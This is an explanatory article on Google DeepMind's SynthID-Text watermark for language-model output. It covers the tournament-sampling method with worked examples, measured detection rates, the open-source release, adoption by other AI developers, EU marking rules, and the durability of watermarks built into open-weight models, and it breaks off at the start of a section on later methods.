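# SynthID-Text: Google DeepMind's open-source text watermark and the case for sharing it

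## How SynthID-Text marks text and what Google released

SynthID-Text is a method for watermarking text written by large language models. It steers the choice of words so that the text carries a statistical pattern that readers cannot notice but a program with the right secret number can measure. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, announced the method in May 2024, when Google began using it in its Gemini chatbot. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) set out the details in the journal Nature on 23 October, and Google published code the same day.

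SynthID-Text is meant to let someone check later whether a particular model produced a text. A company could instead store everything its model writes and search it for matches, but then it would have to keep all its users' conversations. Another option is post hoc detection, in which a classifier judges a text from its style and word statistics. Dathathri and colleagues object that such classifiers perform inconsistently, do badly on kinds of text outside their training data, and may wrongly flag some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often. The classifiers also depend on machine prose differing from human prose, and that difference may shrink as models improve. A generative watermark, which is added while the model writes the text, doesn't depend on that difference.

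A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. SynthID-Text changes only the draw, leaving the model's training and parameters as they were. It replaces part of the randomness with numbers that look random but that anyone with the secret key can recompute later.

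### The seed, the tournament and the score

For each new token, the program combines the four preceding tokens with the watermarking key (the secret number) and runs them through a hash function, which scrambles any input into a number of fixed size. The resulting number is the seed. The same four tokens and key always give the same seed, and nobody can predict it without the key. Earlier watermarks also used this kind of sliding window. DeepMind's new contribution is Tournament sampling, its method for using the seed.

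The program uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a g-value for each round of the tournament. A g-value is a score of 0 or 1, each equally likely. The program then draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. The token with the higher g-value in each pair advances, and a coin flip settles ties. The winners go through further rounds, with new g-values each time, until one token is left, and the program adds that token to the text.

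Three rounds, or layers, need eight candidates. The Nature experiments generally used 30 layers, which would need 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion draws for each token. Dathathri and colleagues describe a vectorised version that avoids these draws by working on the whole list of probabilities at once. The next part of this section does that calculation by hand for a single layer.

To check a text, a detector recomputes the seed at each position, looks up the g-values of the token that actually stands there, and takes the average over all T tokens and all m layers:

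Score = (1 / mT) × (sum of all the g-values)

Unmarked text is unrelated to the key, so its g-values behave like fair coin flips and its score is near 0.5. Marked text scores higher because the sampling favored tokens with high g-values. The detector needs the text, the key and the rule for splitting text into tokens. It doesn't need to run the language model, so checking takes little compute.

### One layer by hand

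Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only A has g = 1 in this layer. Two candidates, drawn from these probabilities, enter the match, and A wins if either of them is A. The chance that neither is A is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so A's probability rises to 0.75. The remaining 0.25 goes to B and C in their original 3:2 ratio, giving them 0.15 and 0.10.

The general rule is short. Write P_G for the total probability of the tokens with g = 1. Each token's new probability is then

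p × (1 + g − P_G),

the form in which He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, write the update. Here P_G is 0.5, so A gets 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, B gets 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and C gets 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, as before.

That looks like a heavy thumb on the scale, and for this one seed it is. But another seed could just as well have favoured B or C. With three tokens there are eight equally likely patterns of g-values:

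| g-values of A, B, C | P_G | New A | New B | New C | Chance that the winner has g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
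| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.655 |

The averages in the bottom row equal the model's original probabilities, and this holds for any list of probabilities. A token's g-value averages 1/2, and so does P_G, because the probabilities add up to 1. These averages cancel in the formula and leave p. A scheme with this property is called non-distortionary. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorems from the Nature paper's supplement, which prove that the scheme is non-distortionary for any number of layers, provided that each match has exactly two competitors.

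The last column of the table is the mark itself. An unmarked token has g = 1 half the time, and here the winner has it 65.5% of the time. There is a quick way to get that number without listing patterns. The two candidates in a match are the same token with probability Σp², the sum of the squared probabilities. In that case the match changes nothing and the winner's expected g-value is 1/2. If the candidates differ, the winner has the better of two independent coin flips, which is 1 with probability 3/4. Putting the two cases together gives

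expected g-value = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − Σp²).

For A, B and C, Σp² is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the formula returns 0.655. Chen, Wu and colleagues derive the same expression, in the form 3/4 − 1/4 Σp², in *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026).

### Why predictable and short texts carry little mark

The formula also shows that the watermark is weak when the model is nearly certain of the next token. If one token has probability 0.99, Σp² is about 0.98 and the expected g-value is about 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance, because both candidates in the tournament are nearly always the same token. The watermark therefore needs entropy, meaning some uncertainty about the next token. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) gives two everyday examples of low entropy: a question about the capital of France and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem.

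How evenly a model spreads probability across possible next tokens depends a good deal on temperature, the setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of temperature on Gumbel sampling, an older watermark that depends on entropy in the same way. On 200-token texts from three open models, the best standard detector missed 18.5% of marked texts at a temperature of 0.3 but only 0.6% at 0.7. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, and that training on human feedback can concentrate it further.

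Longer text makes the watermark easier to detect, because a small bias in each token becomes visible over many tokens, just as a slight bias in a coin shows up over many tosses. With a single layer, the average over T unmarked tokens typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.5/√T. To wrongly flag only 1% of unmarked texts, a detector has to set its threshold about 2.33 times that amount above 0.5. If every token had the probabilities in the worked example, marked text would average 0.655. At 25 tokens the threshold is 0.73, well above that average, so the detector catches only about one marked text in five. It catches roughly half at 57 tokens and nearly all at 200. With tokens like the 0.99 example, catching half would take about 55,000 tokens.

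More layers also help, since 30 layers give 30 g-values per token, but they don't help 30 times as much as one. Each layer uses up some of the randomness in the choice of token, which leaves less for the next. After the layer in which only A had g = 1, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, Σp² has risen to 0.595, and the expected g-value in the next layer is about 0.60. For particular seeds, a layer can do slightly better than the one before it, but Chen and colleagues prove that on average it never does.

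The plain average weights the faint evidence of layer 30 as heavily as the strong evidence of layer 1, which is one reason it is not the best score. DeepMind also offers a weighted mean that counts early layers more, and *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) attributes its better detection rate to the stronger evidence in those layers. A third option, the Bayesian score, is trained on marked and unmarked text to convert the g-values into a probability that the text carries the mark.

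### Repeated contexts and the distortionary setting

The averaging argument depends on a fresh seed for each token. But the same four tokens can recur within a response, and the repeated seed then favours the same words again. Earlier research found that this can harm the text and even trap a model in a loop. SynthID-Text deals with this through repeated context masking. It keeps a list of the four-token windows it has already used, and when one recurs, it draws the next token normally, without a tournament. The published detector leaves those positions out of its score.

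In most of the Nature experiments, the list is reset after each response. This makes the scheme non-distortionary for any single response but not across responses. Two answers to the same question can pass through the same windows and get the same nudges, which makes them somewhat more alike than they would otherwise be. Keeping the list for longer could fix this, but it would require more computation and weaken the mark. With the one-response setting, Google found no measurable loss of quality and a delay of under 1%.

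An operator who cares more about detection can use the distortionary setting, which has more than two competitors in each match. In the worked example, a third competitor raises A's chance from 0.75 to 0.875 when only A has g = 1, and the winner's expected g-value from 0.655 to about 0.73. But the averages over the eight patterns no longer match the original probabilities. A averages 0.485, B 0.306 and C 0.209, so the most likely token becomes slightly less likely overall. Gemini uses the non-distortionary version.

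### How well detection worked

For the Nature paper, Dathathri and colleagues marked the output of three small public models, Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B and the French company Mistral's 7B model. Each model answered questions from ELI5, a collection of English questions that need explanations several sentences long. The non-distortionary test set had 10,000 questions, with human-written answers as the unmarked comparison. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the human answers scored above it, then measured what share of the marked answers did, which is the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%.

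Google DeepMind compared Tournament sampling with the best non-distortionary and distortionary methods it knew of, Gumbel sampling and Soft Red List respectively. Gumbel sampling gives each token one keyed random number and combines it with the model's probability for that token to choose the next token. Soft Red List uses the key to divide the vocabulary into two groups and raises the probability of the tokens in one of them. All the methods used the same four-token seeds and the same masking, so any difference came from how they chose tokens.

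SynthID-Text detected more watermarked text than Gumbel sampling at equal text length. The gap was widest at low temperatures and small at high ones. In tests on 200-token texts from Gemma 7B, it also detected substantially more than Soft Red List for the same effect on text quality. The paper plots true-positive rates against text length but doesn't give the numerical values. It also reports that a detector that leaves uncertain texts unclassified can reach a 95% true-positive rate with 1% false positives on the rest. Presumably, more texts would go unclassified if they were shorter.

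A later test by Chen and colleagues provides figures for 30-layer SynthID-Text on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and a newer Mistral 7B, using prompts from a collection of web pages. Its false-positive limits are at least ten times stricter than the Nature paper's.

| Model | Tokens | Detected at 0.1% false positives | At 0.01% | At 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 150 | 75.1% | 68.3% | 61.9% |
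| Llama-3.2-3B | 250 | 93.8% | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 150 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 250 | 91.9% | 83.2% | 75.0% |

With a hundred more tokens, about a short paragraph, the detector misses fewer than one in ten marked texts instead of a quarter. The same study suggests that the 2024 design could be improved. When Chen and colleagues weakened each layer by mixing in 20% of the probabilities from before it, detection on Llama at 150 tokens rose from 75.1% to 79.7%, because more uncertainty in the choice of token remained for the later layers to use. One newer rival, ENS-MCMark, also did slightly better than standard SynthID-Text on both models, so the Nature paper's claim to beat comparable methods should be read as covering only those available in October 2024.

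All these models are small. If larger models concentrate more probability on their top choice of next token, their text will carry less evidence of the watermark for the same number of tokens, and the rates in the table are probably somewhat optimistic for a frontier chatbot. The rates are also for unedited text.

### What came out in October 2024

In May 2024 Google DeepMind had said it would open-source the text watermark that summer. The code arrived on 23 October, in two forms.

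One release is a GitHub repository, Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024), under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and change the software, including commercially. It contains the marking code, the mean, weighted mean and Bayesian detectors, the human ratings from one of the quality tests, and a notebook that runs the whole process on Gemma or on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. The notes describe it as a reference implementation, "not intended for production use", because the sample code contains a fixed set of keys and its hash function has no guarantee of cryptographic security. Everyone who ran the code unchanged would be applying the same, publicly known watermark.

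For real products, the notes refer readers to the other form, an integration in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running language models. Mullins (2024) announced the integration for Google in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, describing it as open to all developers. The code change, *Add SynthID (watermerking by Google DeepMind)* by the contributor gante (2024), added marking and detector use to the main library and detector training as a research project.

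Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) recommends that developers choose 20 to 30 random whole numbers as keys. The theory describes a single key, but the software takes a list, with one number for each layer. A second setting fixes the length of the window, and its suggested value of 5 covers the token under test and the four before it. The developer should keep both settings private, since anyone who had them could copy the watermark. Each set of keys also needs its own Bayesian detector, trained on at least 10,000 marked and unmarked examples. Models that split text into tokens in the same way can share keys and a detector.

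Google did not release a way to check Gemini's text for the watermark. The published detector uses keys supplied by its user, and with the wrong keys, marked text scores like unmarked text. In 2026, developers who needed to document their compliance with European rules on labelling AI text asked about this on Google's developer forum, in the thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*. A Google representative first told them that text from the API carried no watermark, then corrected this and said it did. The developers could not test either answer. Google later confirmed that no public tool checks text from its hosted Gemini models, and that the open-source detector is only for people who run a model themselves with their own keys. Text support in a Google Cloud detection service was in development, with no release date.

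Access to text detection was once supposed to be wider. Google's 2025 announcement of a checking portal, *SynthID Detector*, listed text among the things a user could upload. Google DeepMind's current page, *Google SynthID*, offers the portal to everyone but names only images, video and audio. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) used the open-source code on a Gemma model because Gemini gave outsiders no detection scores to analyse.

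Four separate things are therefore in play, and it is easy to run them together under the word "open":

| | What it does | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Applies the mark and computes scores | Anyone, since October 2024 |
| Keys | Make one operator's mark different from another's | Each operator; Google keeps Gemini's |
| Trained detector | Turns g-values into a verdict for one set of keys | Each operator trains its own; Google offers no public one for Gemini's text |
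| Model weights | The trained parameters that produce the probabilities | Anyone for Gemma, only Google for Gemini |

SynthID-Text applies the watermark in the code that samples tokens, so the model's weights don't contain it. A developer who downloads Gemma and runs it in Transformers gets unmarked text until they choose keys and turn the watermark on.

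## The argument for sharing the tool, and who has adopted it

Google DeepMind's reasons for giving SynthID-Text away come from three places: the May 2024 blog post by Google DeepMind, the Nature paper, and remarks that Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president of research there, made in October 2024 for Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*. Put together, they amount to roughly this argument, though the division into four premises is a reconstruction:

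1. A detector finds only text that its developer marked, so identifying AI text in general takes many developers.
2. Free, tested code removes the cost of marking.
3. Publishing the method is safe, because each developer keeps its own key secret.
4. The more developers mark their text, the more AI text people can identify.

The blog post ties the release to preventing "widespread misuse of AI-generated content", but it also says that the watermark "isn't a silver bullet" and isn't built to directly stop determined attackers. The claim to test is therefore the fairly modest one that sharing the tool should make more AI text identifiable, mostly text from people who aren't trying to hide that they used AI.

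### Why one developer's mark is not enough

Dathathri and colleagues state the first premise as a limitation of their method. Generative watermarks need "coordination between actors" who run text-generating services, and text from services that don't take part must be identified another way, such as by post hoc detection.

At this stage, recruiting more developers would raise the share of AI text that can be detected far more than improving the detection statistics would. Suppose one developer's models write 30% of the AI text in circulation, and its detector catches 90% of that. The detector then finds 27% of all AI text, and even a perfect detector would find only 30%. If a second developer of the same size starts watermarking its text and has an equally good detector, the total rises to 54%.

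Watermarking may be useful even if only a few providers adopt it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University who works on text watermarks, told Axios that regulators have no way of knowing what share of the content on Facebook or X comes from AI. He said that share would be much easier to determine if the top five providers of text and image models marked their output.

An estimate of the share of marked texts can be accurate even if the detector misjudges some of them. If a detector flags 90% of marked texts and 1% of unmarked ones, and it flags 28% of a large sample, the marked share is (0.28 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 30%. The method suits articles and long reviews better than social media posts, because a 280-character post has only about 70 tokens, which provide little evidence.

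Open-sourcing may also be unnecessary in Thickstun's example, because Google could recruit five large companies by private agreement. Open code makes more difference to the many smaller developers who would never negotiate with Google.

### What marking costs, and what it might lose

A company won't watermark its text if users notice the answers getting worse. To check for this, Google ran a test on live Gemini traffic. It sent a random fraction of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both in favour of the watermarked model, and neither difference was statistically significant. These rates are shares of the ratings users gave, and most chatbot users rate few answers, so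 the number of ratings was presumably well below 20 million.

In a smaller controlled study, human raters compared marked and unmarked Gemma 7B answers to 3,000 of the ELI5 questions side by side on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness and overall quality. They showed no significant preference on any of the five. But both tests evaluated answers one question at a time, so neither could detect a drawback of the design, which is that repeated answers to the same question are somewhat more alike.

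The watermark slows text generation very little. Gemma 7B, running on four of Google's AI chips, took 15.527 milliseconds per token without the watermark and 15.615 with it, an increase of 0.57%. Over a 500-token answer, that adds 0.04 seconds to a wait of nearly 8 seconds. Gumbel sampling and Soft Red List, the two rival methods in the paper, added about half as much delay. The extra work doesn't grow with model size, so the percentage would be smaller for a much larger model.

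Many commercial services speed up generation with speculative sampling, which complicates watermarking. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model accepts or rejects them. Dathathri and colleagues offer two ways to combine this with a watermark. One keeps the watermark at full strength but may slow the service down, while the other maintains speed at the risk of a weaker watermark. They tested the fast version with Gemma 2B drafting three tokens at a time for Gemma 7B, and the large model accepted drafts at almost the same rate as without the watermark.

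All this supports the second premise for marking text, but free code helps with only some of the work of detection. A developer still has to guard the keys, train a detector, run it as a service and deal with people who dispute its results.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, the 2025 paper that tried the open-source code on Gemma, argues that cost is less of an obstacle than the risk of losing users to firms that don't watermark their text.

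OpenAI's history gives this objection some weight. The programmer Willison (2024), quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that in a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Yet Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text. Both results can hold because people can want AI text in general to be detectable without wanting their own to be.

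OpenAI shelved its text watermark in 2024, after having the technology ready for nearly a year. It cited technical problems as well as user resistance. People who say in a survey that they would leave don't always do so. Still, OpenAI already had a working tool, so a free one from Google would have changed little. A rule that applied to OpenAI and its competitors at the same time could change its decision.

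### Separate keys and separate detectors

Kohli told Axios that developers could build the tool into their own systems and "introduce their own private key". Someone who has only the published code therefore can't detect or copy a particular developer's mark. But a secret key doesn't rule out every attack, and the Nature paper lists "stealing, spoofing and scrubbing" (working out a watermark from marked text, forging it, and removing it) among the open problems. Publication also lets outsiders examine the method and improve it. Chen and colleagues, for example, raised its detection rate by weakening each layer.

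The drawback of separate keys is that each developer's text needs its own detector. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that its key can't show whether a different AI wrote a text, even if that AI has its own watermark. A teacher or editor with a text of unknown origin would have to try one detector after another.

False alarms also add up across detectors. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, and their errors are independent, at least one will flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of those texts. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, Chen and colleagues detected the standard 30-layer watermark in only about three quarters of 150-token texts. Sharing a single key would avoid the problem, but any developer with the key could then forge the others'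 watermarks.

For now, most people can't try even one of these detectors on text. Google has no public tool for checking whether text came from Gemini, and its detector portal handles only images, video and audio.

Anthropic and OpenAI let some outsiders use their detection tools. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU. Businesses that must check their own Claude output can also apply.

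OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case. It keeps the detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives" (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Another argument for restricting access is that anyone with unlimited use of a detector could keep editing a text until the detector no longer flagged it. But the fourth premise is about what people can identify, and at present only selected organisations can identify watermarked text.

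Even a correct detection doesn't show that AI composed the text, since the watermark only reflects the model's choice of words. Anthropic points out that a translation by Claude is watermarked throughout, because Claude chose every word, while a human text that Claude has only proofread may contain too little of the watermark to detect. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the detector can't distinguish it from an essay written entirely by Claude.

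### Who marks text

Three of the largest developers have adopted text watermarks, and two of them use SynthID-Text or a version of it.

| Developer | Text watermark | Where it applies | Who can check text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website, Gemini API, AI Studio | No public tool |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text with Anthropic's own key | Supported Claude models worldwide, including through cloud partners | Eligible organisations, in a private preview |
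| OpenAI | textGrain, OpenAI's own system | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible users in the EU; selected models in the API worldwide if the customer opts in | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's adoption of the method is the best evidence that sharing worked. Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026 and credits the Nature paper for the method, though it doesn't say whether its engineers used Google's code. It also relies on Google's quality tests, citing the Gemini ratings and the rater study alongside its own internal testing in its explanation for users. A competitor could therefore use both Google's method and the evidence for it without repeating an experiment on 20 million responses.

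By November the watermark covered Anthropic's newest models and several older ones, including when customers used them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic notes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not watermark its text reliably if a customer changes the temperature or either of two other sampling settings.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) presents its text watermark as a response to European law and calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". Rijo reports that in OpenAI's tests on psychology texts, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages, with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Detection was substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

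OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison. It plans to open-source textGrain too, so developers may soon be able to choose between free tools from two major laboratories.

OpenAI's decision is more striking because it uses SynthID for other media. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced SynthID watermarks for images in May, through a partnership with Google, and for audio in July. NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Apple have also adopted SynthID for media other than text. Lists of SynthID's partners can therefore overstate the adoption of SynthID-Text. Anthropic is the only major developer besides Google known to use it. Smaller developers may well be using the open-source version without announcing it, since they don't have to ask Google's permission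 or report their use.

The timing suggests that regulation moved the large companies. Google released the code in October 2024. Anthropic announced its version almost 22 months later, less than two weeks after a European marking requirement took effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cite that law as their reason, and Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) also attributes the shift to regulation. Free code probably made compliance easier for Anthropic, but the code alone hadn't persuaded either company to mark text.

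### How far adoption is still voluntary

The duty comes from Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI systems to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text their systems produce. This has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

A Code of Practice sets out one way to do it. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the Code as voluntary, but the duty in the Act still applies to companies that don't sign. A signatory that follows the Code is presumed to comply with the law. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, anyone else has to show that its own approach works as well. Anthropic puts the number of signatories at around 190, and Information Age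 names Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that agreed to the Code.

For most content, the Code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and texts under 200 tokens are exempt. Signatories may also choose to keep logs or fingerprints of what their systems generate. The Code lets them choose which watermark to use, so OpenAI could comply with its own system.

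Signatories must also offer a way to detect their marks, generally free of charge. According to WSGR Data Advisor's summary, it must be available to end-users, authorities and businesses that deploy AI systems. The restricted detectors now on offer may not meet that requirement, although Anthropic describes its private preview as consistent with the Code.

Signatories must also make their watermark detection work across providers by 2 February 2027. They can offer a standard way for software to query their detectors, put a publicly readable signpost in the content, or join a shared detection service. A signpost or shared service would spare a teacher or editor from trying every company's detector in turn, but the combined false-alarm rate would still need controlling if a single result came from checking many keys.

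The duty also applies to companies that build on someone else's model. The developers who questioned Google in *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* included the maker of a small game and a firm that provides a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain. Both believed they were responsible for marking under Article 50(2), and both wanted to rely on Google's watermark. One participant read the Commission's guidelines as allowing this only if a means of detection was also available, so the lack of a public detector is a compliance problem for them.

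Open code may matter most to companies that build chatbots on downloaded models. No supplier marks the text for them, but they can switch on SynthID-Text in the Transformers library, choose their own keys and train their own detectors.

Marking is still largely voluntary outside the EU, and the two companies that announced watermarks in 2026 took different approaches. Anthropic marks text worldwide, partly because it doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", and is still evaluating other approaches. OpenAI marks text by default only in the EU. Abu-Fadel (2026) notes in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* that the company hasn't said whether this will change. An American ChatGPT user therefore gets unmarked text by default and can post it anywhere, including on European sites.

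The position of publishers of open-weight models is less settled. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission counts providers of generative models, as well as providers of finished systems, among those who may want to sign the Code. JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the Code's first draft went further and suggested that open-weight models carry marks encoded in their weights during training. SynthID-Text would not have met that suggestion, because it works in the sampling code and leaves the weights unmarked. The final text, according to WSGR Data Advisor's summary, presents marking at the model level as something that system providers may rely on.

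## Why the mark is hard to keep on models with open weights

Google can mark Gemini's text because it runs the sampling code, the only place where SynthID-Text acts. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them with their own sampling code, so the publisher can't control whether the text is marked. Ordinary sampling code adds no watermark, so users don't have to remove or disable one to get unmarked text.

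Dathathri and colleagues concede in the Nature paper that "enforcing watermarking on these models deployed in a decentralized manner is difficult", and they propose no remedy. Because the code is free, people who run open models could still choose to watermark their output, so adoption depends largely on who those people are.

### A host, an app developer and a home user

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access, as Google does with Gemini. The company can turn on SynthID-Text with its own keys, and its customers can't turn it off. The method works with any sampling setting that leaves at least two tokens to choose between, so the company can't mark text when a customer is allowed to set the model to always pick the most likely token.

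The host also has a commercial reason to hesitate about watermarking. Another company can sell access to the same weights, so a customer who dislikes the watermark can get the same model without it elsewhere. OpenAI worried that users would resist a watermark even though no competitor could offer ChatGPT's models without one. A host whose competitor offers the same model has more reason to worry, unless the law requires both to watermark.

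A developer who builds an open-weight model into an app can mark its text too, provided the model runs on the developer's servers. The watermark is weaker if the app runs the model on the user's phone or laptop, because the watermarking keys are then stored on that device, and anyone who extracted them could put the developer's mark on other text.

A person who runs a model at home decides alone whether to mark its text, and has little reason to, since the benefit goes to other people. Marking would also achieve little, because nobody else would have a detector for that person's keys. Shared code can help the host and the app developer if they choose to mark text, but it can't make the home user do so.

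Gemma does not watermark text by default in the Transformers library. A publisher could try to reach home users with a default watermark, but it would need keys, and keys that came with every copy would be public, so anyone could forge the mark. The default would also apply only in programs whose developers had included it.

Publishers could instead put a mark into the weights before release. In *OpenStamp*, Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) were still trying to encourage developers to do this in August 2026, which suggests it was not yet routine. They released marked versions of four popular open models along with their code.

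### Writing a mark into the weights

To build in a mark, the publisher alters the model so that ordinary sampling produces marked text. The publisher keeps a secret key and can later test a text for the mark. One key covers every copy of the model, and the home user doesn't have to do anything. A built-in mark shows which model wrote a text, whereas a host's SynthID-Text mark shows who was running the model.

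A publisher can build a watermark into a model's weights through distillation. It applies a sampling-time watermark to the model and trains a second copy to imitate the resulting probabilities. If the training works, the copy produces watermarked text with no special sampling code.

GaussMark takes a more direct route. It adds a small random number to each weight in one part of the network, and those random numbers, written ξ, are the key. To test a text y, the publisher uses the original model to compute a gradient, ∇ log p(y), which gives the direction to shift those weights in order to make the text more probable. The score measures how well that direction lines up with the key:

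score = (ξ · ∇ log p(y)) / (σ × ‖∇ log p(y)‖),

where σ is the standard deviation of the random numbers. If the text has nothing to do with the key, the top line is a weighted sum of independent normal random numbers, and its standard deviation is exactly the bottom line. The score therefore follows the standard normal distribution whatever the text, and a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false positives. Text from the marked model tends to score higher, because the key has already shifted the model towards such text. The test requires running the model, so it takes more computing power than SynthID-Text's detector.

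### What happens when people change the model

People who download weights often modify them. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed durability as a requirement for built-in marks. Durability is how well a mark remains detectable after the model's parameters change, unlike robustness, which concerns changes to the text.

Researchers chose four common kinds of change to model weights to test, after surveying the research literature and popular models on Hugging Face. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. Pruning sets some weights to zero. Merging blends the weights of two models, and fine-tuning trains a model further on new text. People make all these changes for reasons unrelated to watermarks.

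The researchers put several marks into Meta's Llama-2-7B and applied the changes. Each altered model then wrote 100 continuations of news-style passages, each 200 tokens long. The figures below are true-positive rates at a 5% false-positive rate. The distilled mark is a version of Soft Red List, the older watermark that favours a group of tokens selected by a key.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled mark | GaussMark |
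|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4-bit quantisation, three methods | 0.98–0.99 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Pruning half the weights, three methods | 0.98–1.00 | 0.91–0.97 |
| Even merge with the unmarked original | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Full fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 500 steps | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Full fine-tuning on general web text, 2,500 steps | 0.22 | 0.29 |

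Quantisation and pruning did little damage to the mark, as one would expect of methods designed to preserve the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on web text did far more damage. A detector that flags 22% of marked texts and 5% of unmarked ones still picks up some signal, but it is of little use for judging a single document.

Each rate comes from only 100 texts, so 0.22 and 0.29 both have a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The test therefore doesn't establish that GaussMark lasts longer than the distilled mark. The fall from 0.99 is much too large to be due to chance.

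The merging test is harsher than most real cases because the second model had no mark. People usually merge models that descend from the same release, and if that release had a mark, all of them would start with it.

The damage from fine-tuning also depends on the method and the data. LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, restricts how the weights can change. After 2,500 steps of LoRA on web text, the distilled mark scored 0.52, but after as many steps on mathematics it still scored 0.99. The second score somewhat overstates the mark's durability, because the test texts were news-style passages. When Gloaguen and colleagues tested the maths-tuned models on mathematics, detection was significantly worse. A mark can therefore survive in general prose but fade in the kind of text the model was fine-tuned to write.

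A marked model gradually loses the watermark's word preferences when it is trained on ordinary text, which doesn't have them. In *OpenMarkX*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a marked model further and found that detection collapsed if the new text was unmarked but held up if it was marked.

Using more training text to distill the mark into a model helps it survive fine-tuning. In a smaller experiment with the GPT-2 architecture, Gloaguen and colleagues distilled a mark using about 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detector caught 84% of marked texts instead of 73%, again with 5% false positives. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it caught 91% instead of 66%. But the researchers caution that the approach would be expensive for real models and that results from such a small model may not carry over.

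### What later methods gained

Three later methods improve on these marks, but their tests used different models, false-positive rates and types of fine-tuning, so the scores below can be compared only within each study.

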